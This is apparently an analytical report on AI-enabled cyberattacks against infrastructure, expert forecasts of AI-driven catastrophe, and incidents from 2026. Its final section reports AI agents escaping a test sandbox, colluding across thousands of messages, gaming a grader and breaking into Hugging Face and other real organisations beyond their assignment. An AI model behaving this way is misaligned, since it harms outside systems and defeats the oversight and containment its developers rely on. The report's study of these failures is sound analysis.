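An intruder who reaches a plant's control systems also has to understand how the plant works. Two waterworks may have different pumps, controllers and chemicals, so a plan for attacking one may fail at the other. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, the United States and Israel spent years preparing Stuxnet, the program they used against Iran's nuclear centrifuges in 2009, and tested it on a physical replica of the equipment.

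Many plants have safety systems that stop the machinery when a pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. In 2017, hackers linked to Russia attacked the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Adevărul reports that the attack could have caused a major accident if the hackers' software had not shut the plant down by mistake.

If the automatic controls fail, staff can often run the equipment by hand, provided enough of them still know how. This limits how long an attack can keep a service down. Duration and scale matter because damage to one plant is rarely a catastrophe. A town can bring in drinking water for a few days, but a large region would struggle to do so for weeks.

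Many attackers also have reasons to hold back. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told TechTarget that criminal gangs want money and that hurting people is bad for business. Governments have to expect retaliation. Neither reason would restrain a group that wanted to cause deaths, so it matters whether AI can give such a group the skill to carry out an attack.

AI probably helps attackers most with understanding the plant. Robert Lee, chief executive of Dragos, a company that defends industrial systems, told the Financial Times that hackers can now have a language model read equipment manuals and study past accidents. According to Antena 3, he added that operators often protected this equipment poorly because it was so hard to attack. If he is right, a lot of weakly defended equipment becomes exposed at once when attacks require less skill. AI helps less with the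 other obstacles, since a model cannot stop an engineer from closing a valve by hand.

### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and took vast amounts of official data and citizens' records. In January the attacker also got into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered files from the campaign, and Dragos analysed more than 350 of them, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written.

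According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, including one 17,000-line program, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. As far as Dragos could tell, the attacker had no plan to target industrial equipment before having Claude survey the office network. Claude found a server that linked the office to the plant's control systems, identified its function and rated it a valuable target. It then tried many passwords on the server, but none worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got into the industrial systems.

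Dragos found only well-known methods in the intrusion and no new way of attacking industrial equipment, and said it was not currently seeing attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. Its analysts were more struck by Claude's speed. Claude picked out the server within hours of getting into the office network, a job that normally takes people considerably longer. Some accounts claimed more than the evidence supports. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) called the intrusion a "sophisticated takeover attempt", and in WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, the chief executive of another security company described AI tools as "lowering the barrier to entry almost to zero".

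Dragos's reading fits the facts better, because the attacker did fail to get in. But only a password stopped the attempt, so we can't tell from this case whether Claude could have run the pumps or defeated a safety system. It is also worrying that Claude looked for industrial equipment without being asked. A thief who comes for data may now learn by accident that a waterworks is within reach, which puts more people in a position to attack one.

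### Industrial controllers in the United States

American agencies issued two detailed warnings in 2026 about programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and motors. The FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury published the first, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), in April and updated it in July. It reports that hackers linked to Iran had been disrupting controllers since at least March. The victims included local governments, water systems and energy companies, and some lost money.

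At one victim, the hackers changed a controller's program so that it overrode the instructions that kept the equipment within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so a system could become dangerous without its operators knowing. These changes came closer to causing an accident than anything in the Monterrey case, but the agencies' description of the attacks does not mention AI. The hackers used the manufacturers' own software to reach controllers that the owners had set up badly and left open to the internet.

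In the summer, attacks on more than 30 community water and sewage services in Minnesota caused flooding and loss of pressure and took at least one whole facility offline, according to Blaze Media's *Now that everything is computer* (2026). Other reports describe more than 100 affected facilities across at least a dozen states, and official advice to boil water in Georgia. In Britain, a cyberattack linked to Iran shut down a small power generator for four days in July but did not endanger the wider grid. The writer Michael Snyder quotes these reports in a newsletter about AI cyberattacks, but the passages about Britain and the water systems do not mention AI.

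AI does have a clear role in the second warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, which the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published on 19 August 2026. The agencies found that unnamed attackers were using AI to write scripts that exploited known weaknesses in Siemens controllers and looked like ordinary monitoring tools. They wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to do this, but gave no measurements.

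The agencies called the threat active rather than theoretical, but thought the attackers were probably exploring and preparing. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also describes mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. Besides the usual defences, the NSA (2026) urged owners to take the controllers off the internet wherever possible.

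### Supermarket refrigerators in Europe

In October 2026, hackers got into the refrigeration controls of hundreds of French shops, which had to take chilled and frozen food off sale. A second wave of attacks at the start of November reportedly hit at least nine countries, from Portugal to Estonia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (2026). The hackers set some units to 50°C. TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators* reports that the Swedish chain ICA had problems at 23 shops, eight of which had to throw food away.

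Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the French refrigerators were connected directly to the internet with default passwords. The centre's director of operations, Paul Chichester, said this "wasn't an AI attack", according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace was more cautious, saying there was no evidence of AI and that the methods did not require it. Investigators have not identified the attackers, so nobody can yet say how they prepared.

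These attacks suggest that differences between industrial sites may offer less protection than expected. Many shops had the same few makes of controller, and an intruder can raise the temperature of a shop's freezers without special knowledge of the shop. At a butcher's in Athens, where someone had set a unit to 150°C, a technician intervened manually and regained control after two hours, and the meat was unharmed. Spoiled medicines could be more serious than spoiled food, but officials have not confirmed any breach of medical refrigeration in this campaign, according to Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe’s Supermarkets*.

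The Korea Times puts the cost in the millions of dollars. If the November wave cost $10 million, 100 such waves would reach the $1 billion in California's definition of a catastrophic risk, and 10,000 would reach $100 billion.

Some cyberattacks in 2026 had physical effects and others used AI, but none is publicly known to have done both. That may change, because the AI-written scripts in the August warning target Siemens controllers, including some models that the hackers linked to Iran had already attacked.

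### Outages without an attacker

US officials blamed hurried software updates, not attacks, for some of the failures that alarmed people in November 2026, Antena 3 reports. Within about a week, outages blocked Microsoft email in 70 countries, stopped all air traffic in the United States and disrupted a classified network at the NSA.

AI may have contributed indirectly, because it had found many of the flaws that organisations were rushing to repair at a pace their systems could not cope with. But the outages are better evidence of how far one fault can spread when many organisations depend on the same software, and they should not be counted as AI attacks.

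### A week without power for 100 million people

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack on the grid would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage.

That is 700 million person-days without power, at an average cost of about $143 each. American economic output is around $250 per person per day, so the estimate amounts to losing a little over half of normal output. This seems plausible for a region where most businesses have closed but some have generators and others can make up the lost work later.

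GovAI describes such a blackout as about 10,000 times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far. One ten-thousandth of 700 million person-days is 70,000. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid cut power to roughly 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most about 56,000 customer-days, so GovAI's comparison looks about right. The United States had not had a large-scale breach of its grid by March 2026, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026).

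GovAI considered two ways attackers could cause the blackout. They could physically damage critical equipment, or they could set off a cascade, in which each failure overloads other parts of the grid, and then keep the power from coming back. GovAI found no single technical step that makes either impossible. The main difficulty is organisational, because the attackers would have to combine many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets.

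Mass hacking of the kind that criminals did with ARTEX would not be enough to cause a blackout. Data thieves can steal from whichever victims are weak, but a blackout requires control of particular sites at the same time. If it took 50 sites, and each attempt succeeded 7% of the time, about the rate among the ConnectWise customers, the attackers could expect to get into three or four. Large teams of AI agents might become good at coordinating such attacks, which would make this easier.

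GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for expensive safeguards. An AI system that let low-skilled people carry out such an attack would probably also create worse dangers in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out, but outside open conflict the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them, so it is unclear how much the risk would rise if AI made the attack easier for them.

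GovAI thinks attacks that do $10 billion of damage would be much easier to carry out and might be a more useful threshold. If the cost of a blackout is proportional to the number of people affected and how long it lasts, $10 billion of damage corresponds to ten million people losing power for a week, or 100 million for about 17 hours.

Other assumptions give much higher losses. Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge imagined an attack that left 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. without power, and estimated the economic loss at up to $1 trillion, according to Insurance Journal. That is up to ten times GovAI's figure for a similar number of people. The Lloyd's scenario also includes deaths, which a dollar threshold doesn't count.

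### What practitioners expect

Lee thinks the situation is less bad than people like to imagine but worse than most of them realise. In September, Dario Amodei forecast that AI agents might be able to take over the internet. Lee, like many security specialists, thinks this and other theoretical disasters that AI executives describe distract from the attacks people are already carrying out with AI. He agrees with Amodei that people will die, but his reason is that criminals and middlemen can now get abilities that only armies and intelligence agencies used to have. He thinks it is safe to predict that attacks on operational technology will kill people. He said that defenders could win but would not.

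Adevărul gives no date for the deaths Lee expects, so no year without such deaths could refute his prediction. Lee also runs Dragos, which sells protection against such attacks. But Dragos could have exaggerated the Monterrey case and chose not to, which makes his warning more credible.

Several of the seven former officials and security experts who described a major AI-enabled attack for Axios' *The Big One* (2026) also pointed to how vulnerable utilities are. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers it "highly likely" that AI-powered malicious software will feature in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*. This prediction is easier to check than Lee's, but it could come true without anyone being hurt, for example if an attack locked a hospital's office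 computers for a day.

Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says his reasonable worst case is an attack that partly uses AI and accidentally gets out of control, like a much more powerful NotPetya or WannaCry. WannaCry, which officials attributed to North Korea, infected computers in more than 150 countries in 2017. In Martin's scenario, ambulances would have to turn back and shops could not take payments.

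Such an attack would avoid most of the obstacles that protect industrial equipment, because it could do its damage through ordinary computers. It would not need coordination, since the software would spread by itself. To cause $100 billion in damage, it would still have to be ten times as costly as NotPetya, but that gap is probably smaller than the one between the Ukrainian blackout and GovAI's scenario.

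### Deaths

A cyberattack that did not involve industrial equipment has already contributed to at least one death. In June 2024, criminals used ransomware against Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. A year later, the trust that runs King's College Hospital said a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. It listed a long wait for a blood test result as one of several contributing factors and did not mention AI.

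It is hard to prove that a computer attack caused a death. In 2020, a woman in Germany died after an attack on a Düsseldorf hospital's computers forced her ambulance to go to another city, but prosecutors concluded that the delay had not caused her death. If an attack like the one Martin describes delayed treatment at hundreds of hospitals, it might kill more than the 50 people in California's definition, but investigators might be able to confirm only a few of the deaths.

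## Expert forecasts of catastrophe and how accurate they have been

Unlike Robert Lee's warning, the predictions researchers have collected from experts and superforecasters since 2022 include a date and a threshold of harm. They range from about a 0.01% chance of catastrophe in a year to more than 20% over five years, largely because the researchers asked different people different questions.

### The 2022 tournament

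From June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of whom specialised in biological risk. Williams reports the results on biology in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

The median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and the median biorisk expert gave 3%. The question, which did not mention AI, defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, these forecasts come to about 0.01% and 0.04% a year.

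The experts' 3% deserves little weight because only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, and the institute had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. In a reply to a reader, Williams agreed that these experts were probably more worried than a typical group of health security specialists.

The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. The median expert expected no biological weapon to kill more than 100,000 people before 2050, whether a state or anyone else used it. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular causes, or may have been thinking of causes that the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own. They may also have expected the danger to come mainly after 2050.

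Most teams estimated from history that natural epidemics killing more than 1% of the world's population within five years had occurred at a rate of roughly 0.3% a year, which would imply a 20 to 24% chance of another by 2100. The median forecasts were much lower, at about 4% for superforecasters and 8% for experts, mostly because forecasters expected modern medicine to reduce the risk.

Engineered pathogens have no comparable record. Forecasters disagreed about whether to count failed attacks, how hard it would be to make a sufficiently dangerous virus, and who would want one. Many doubted that a government would choose a weapon it could not aim, but others replied that a group that wanted to kill indiscriminately might choose one for that reason.

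Four months of discussion did little to settle the tournament's larger disagreements. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The organisers excluded the questions about catastrophic pathogens from the discussion because they feared it would generate dangerous ideas, so participants had no chance to resolve their disagreement about those questions.

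### An epidemic in 2028

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey on how AI might affect the risk of a much smaller disaster, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 of the best general forecasters. The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The general forecasters gave similar answers.

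By the experts' estimates, safeguards could also remove about 90% of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if governments also required DNA companies to screen customers and orders, and if AI companies kept their best models closed and protected them against jailbreaks. These safeguards would work less well if open-weight models were good enough to help an attacker. By 2026, the best open-weight models scored higher on the text questions in the virology test than OpenAI's o3 had scored on the whole test.

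Participants considered AI matching the top virologists a major warning sign, but most expected it only after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio to compare o3 with teams of virologists, and found that o3 had already reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. Most participants were therefore wrong by at least five years.

Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the yearly risk is now about 1.5%. However, the institute surveyed 77 different forecasters after August 2025, when o3's result was public, and their median for 2028 was again 0.3%. Their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have made the estimate slightly higher.

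The two results may not contradict each other. Someone who expects AI to pass a test after 2030, when asked to suppose it passes by early 2026, will probably imagine that AI has improved at many other things too, and the 1.5% may reflect all of those advances. If AI passes the test without the other advances, the risk may rise much less. A "what if" forecast is therefore a poor guide to how worried people will be when the condition comes true.

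### The novice trial

The 77 forecasters made the opposite mistake about the 2025 laboratory trial. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them what share of novices would complete all three core tasks, with and without AI.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

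The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose median forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and the virologists did worst, perhaps because people who do laboratory work every day forget how hard it is to learn. The groups were small, though, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

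The virologists appear to have predicted more accurately how much AI would help. Their medians imply that it would make novices 1.3 times as likely to succeed, while the superforecasters' medians imply it would make them twice as likely. The trial's best estimate was 1.42 times as likely for a typical task. The virologists seem to have overestimated novices' abilities more than AI's.

The same distinction explains part of the overall error. The 77 forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate by about 2.25. If they had known that 6.6% would succeed without AI, the same multiplier would have given a forecast of about 15% with AI, instead of 27%. Chance may explain some of the rest, because only four of the 77 people in the AI group finished. That result is compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 13%, and the superforecasters' 16% was only slightly above that range.

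Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The institute wrote in its summary that most forecasters lowered their estimates, but by its own figures 26 did so, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs. Among the 15 who had best predicted the trial's results, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

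A small change was reasonable because the outbreak question included laboratory accidents and attacks by experts or states, and the trial provided little evidence about any of these. The forecasters said they would respond more strongly to a later trial in which AI did help. Their median estimate would be 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded with AI.

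### Two opposite errors

Forecasters expected too little of AI on a virology test and too much of it in a laboratory, perhaps partly because the surveys took place at different times. Those asked about the test answered before o3's result, while those asked about laboratory work answered after a year of news about AI beating experts and may have overcorrected.

A single mistaken belief could also produce both errors. Suppose someone thinks that a model could pass a hard troubleshooting test only if it were good enough to coach a beginner through real experiments. Since coaching is difficult, they will expect it to be years before a model passes the test. When one does pass, they will expect beginners with AI to do well in the laboratory. Both predictions fail because a model can pass the test without being good enough to coach a beginner.

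The 2022 tournament shows a similar pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the predictions with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that were known by 2025. Participants underestimated AI's scores on three written benchmarks. They were even further off about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

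The same people were too optimistic about physical technology. They expected machines to remove at least 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was about 10,000. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. These errors about two climate technologies are weak evidence about biology, but they fit the idea that people underestimate progress in software and overestimate how quickly the physical world changes.

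Forecasters may now be making the first error again. After seeing the trial's results, they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated it with 2026 models, and 11% if it was repeated in 2030. Half of them predicted between 6% and 7.5% for 2026. That range looks too narrow, because many novices failed after getting bad advice about cloning, and at least one 2026 model gives the right advice.

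### From a gain in skill to expected deaths

Righetti's model of lone-wolf attacks multiplies estimates of several factors instead of relying on a single estimate of the overall probability. The table gives the main estimates from the full report. An arrow shows how an estimate changes if AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus and helps attackers to plan.

| | Biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
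|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past other obstacles, such as the police | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million able people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

(Righetti's table labels the third row as the share of people who would be stopped, but the totals only work if it is the share who would get through.)

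For the graduates, 20 million × 1% × 26% gives 52,000 able people without AI. At 0.03 attempts per million able people a year, the yearly chance of an attack from this group would be about 0.16%. With AI, 572,000 graduates are able and each is twice as likely to try, which raises the chance to 3.4%. Adding the other two groups brings the yearly chance of an attack to about 0.8% without AI and 5.7% with it.

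Righetti assumes that one attack in five would start an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. That makes the yearly chance of such an epidemic about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it. Righetti's simulations, which allow for uncertainty in every estimate, gave 0.15% and 1.05%.

The average epidemic in the model kills 2.5 million people. Multiplying that by the simulated probabilities gives about 3,800 expected deaths a year without AI and 26,000 with it. Righetti reports 2,000 and 14,000, probably because these are medians, and a few extremely deadly epidemics pull the average well above the median. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, the level of harm OpenAI calls severe.

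In the model without AI, the biologists account for about three quarters of the risk, although they are by far the smallest group. With AI, the graduates account for 60%. The model assumes that people become twice as willing to attack when success looks easier. Without that assumption, the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

Willingness is also the hardest number to estimate. In Righetti's comparison, the record of people who sought biological weapons and might have chosen to cause an epidemic if they could suggests about 0.01 attempts per million people a year, and the record of attempts to assassinate American presidents suggests about 0.1. Righetti's figure for graduates falls between these at 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. The estimate of the graduates' share of the risk would be ten times too high if the true figure were 0.003, and ten times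 too low if it were 0.3.

The abstract on Righetti's web page at GovAI gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, while the full report gives a rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The full report's figures are the better ones to use, because the report was peer reviewed and its tables and calculations match its summary. GovAI does not explain the difference, but the web page probably still shows the abstract of an earlier draft.

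The lower figures also appear in the full report, as the median estimates of six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model. Their agreement with Righetti is weaker support than it seems, because they read Righetti's reasoning in a draft before giving their own numbers. The reviewers also disagreed so much that some of their ranges did not overlap.

### The survey of 272 AI experts

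Saeri and colleagues got far higher numbers from the 272 AI experts they surveyed in late 2025. They ran three rounds using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

The experts on average saw a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures. They saw a 12% chance with what Saeri and colleagues called pragmatic and cost-effective measures. For dangerous capabilities, an overlapping category that includes unintended harm, the averages were 21.5% and 12%. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

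The longer period explains only part of the gap between these numbers and the epidemic forecasts. A 0.3% chance each year adds up to about 1.5% over five years, which is a fourteenth of 21%. The survey's higher death threshold, more than a million compared with 100,000 in the epidemic study, should have lowered its estimates.

However, the survey's threshold could also be met without any deaths, by a loss of more than $100 billion or an outcome such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, which would come to about $105 billion over five years at that rate. Respondents who added up the damage from many separate crimes could have considered a $100 billion loss quite likely, although AI would cause only some of it.

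The survey also covered many more dangers, so the experts could have expected a catastrophe without expecting an engineered epidemic. Its category of weapons and cyberattacks included chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons as well as biological ones, and it did not exclude their use by states at war.

The choice of experts probably mattered too. Saeri and colleagues asked people who work on AI, while the epidemic study asked people who work on biology and biosecurity. AI specialists may know more about how fast the models are improving, and biologists more about what can go wrong in a laboratory. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about its dangers.

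Saeri and colleagues reported means, while the epidemic study reported medians. If nine people say 1% and one says 50%, the median is 1% but the mean is 5.9%. The format may have raised the numbers further, because respondents spread their probability over five levels of severity, and anyone who had no idea and split it evenly would have put 20% on "catastrophic".

There is some reason to suspect that this happened. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks in the survey at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% or more. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably connected. But even with mitigation, none of the 24 risks got less than 5%, which suggests that the experts were reluctant to give very low numbers. The 21% is better evidence that AI experts rank weapons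 and cyberattacks among the worst dangers than of how likely a catastrophe is.

### Forecasts from 2026

A newer survey asked about a lower threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives the median estimate of the chance of such an event by 2050 as 62% among AI experts and 70% among superforecasters. Members of the public said 35%.

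If such an event occurs by 2050, both groups thought it had a 50% chance of happening by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives an overall chance of roughly 16 to 18% by 2031. The forecasters most often expected the event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Fewer expected it to come from people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

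The newer survey's result makes the 21% in Saeri and colleagues' survey of 272 experts look too high. Any single AI-driven event that killed a million people or cost $100 billion would also count in the newer survey, which includes accidents and sets the threshold at only 50 deaths. The newer survey's probability should therefore be higher, but it is slightly lower. The 272 experts may have been counting accumulated losses or political harm, or they may have been more pessimistic.

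The median expert in the newer survey gave a 0.08% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030 if AI progresses slowly, and a 1% chance if it progresses rapidly. The chances by 2100 were 2% and 10%. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Experts may therefore disagree about the danger because they disagree about how good AI will become.

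*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) is a cyber counterpart to Righetti's epidemic model. It covers programs that spread from one computer to another and destroy data, as NotPetya did. Halstead and Righetti asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the powerful exploits such programs need. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

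The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative and find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as good as Mythos, without safeguards, would be enough. If it would be, forecasters have again expected a capability to arrive years later than it did.

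### How far to trust the numbers

No one has yet shown that anyone can forecast catastrophes like these accurately. If 1,000 independent events each have a 0.3% chance of happening, about three should happen. Researchers would need a record of that size to tell whether a forecaster's 0.3% is right or should be 0.1%, and no such record exists for engineered epidemics. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* makes a similar point about the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI.

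The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate the tournament's participants had been so far and how likely they thought the long-term disasters were, so a good record on ordinary questions does not show whose forecasts of disaster to trust. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Experts did better on AI benchmarks, giving the actual outcomes an average probability of 25%, compared with 10% for superforecasters. In the novice trial, the superforecasters did better.

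Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. A forecaster who always predicts no catastrophe, as the first rule does, will be right every year until one happens. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to prefer these surveys to the opinion of any one executive or critic.

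A median doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. In the survey of 77 forecasters, the middle half of the first estimates of the chance of an outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Reading one another's forecasts and the trial's results narrowed the range, but forecasters can converge by copying one another as well as by learning from better evidence.

Older forecasts of terrorism are still hard to score. Righetti cites a 2005 survey for US senator Richard Lugar in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Insurgents in Iraq put chlorine in truck bombs in 2006 and 2007, but nobody carried out a mass-casualty attack with a biological or nuclear weapon. The accuracy of the forecast therefore depends on which kind of attack the experts had in mind.

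The safest use of these forecasts is to compare situations. Forecasters in several studies agree that more capable AI would raise the risk severalfold and that safeguards would remove much of the increase. Those judgements are also untested, but forecasters can make them without knowing whether the starting risk is 0.03% or 3%. Breaking a forecast into steps, as Righetti does, shows where people disagree, but it may not make the forecast more accurate. The workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) leaves open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a model's ability would help with a single step of a cyberattack.

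Forecasts about smaller harms can be checked much sooner. In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progressed slowly and $31 billion if it progressed rapidly. The FBI's total for the year will show whether either figure was close, though not how much of the loss AI caused.

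## July to December 2026: agents attack real systems and the warnings shorten to months

In July 2026, a month after the Forecasting Research Institute's latest survey closed, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without being told to. In September, Dario Amodei warned that a more capable group of such agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

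### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym on several models. In each task, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to see what they could do, and it meant them to work alone and without internet access. The agents escaped the test environment, and from 11 July hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

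Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had contacted one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of these agents joined the attack. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

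Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated grader worked, rather than to steal answers. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks soon found the hidden text by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. According to OpenAI, its grader never made that check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

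The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into OpenAI's own research computers before its security staff noticed them on 19 July. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

The July attack did minor harm, but no person chose the target or approved any of the steps. It therefore seems to meet the human-oversight condition in California's definition of catastrophic risk, unlike the espionage campaign of 2025, though the harm fell far short of the law's thresholds.

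The agents' cooperation worried many researchers more than the damage did. Some agents took part after noting in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assignment. Others ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. But OpenAI found that the agents sometimes ignored one another's requests and got in one another's way.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. One of these agents was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the hacking. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators did not notice it lying but were not confident they would have. The number of messages is probably more reliable than the finding about motive, which depends on interpreting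 what the agents wrote.

### Poor security or misaligned models

Ross McKerchar, the security chief at Sophos, saw the break-in mainly as a failure to contain a test. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, he argues that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. OpenAI's own timeline supports this reading. An agent left the first message for others on 12 May, nearly ten weeks before the company understood what was happening. In late May, one team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

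The other reading is that the models were misaligned, meaning they pursued aims or used methods their developers did not intend. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. OpenAI's researchers found that cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then reinforced it. The agents also rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and picked up goals from one another.

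Both readings of the July attack are right. Better isolation would have stopped it, but the models would still have been inclined to cheat and to keep going. That inclination matters more when customers deliberately give agents internet access, because the agents are then no longer confined to a test environment.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. The company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

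In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and withdrew that judgement. The incidents involved four different models:

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and took data | Recognised that the company was real and assumed it was part of the exercise |
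| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Insisted that it was in a simulation |
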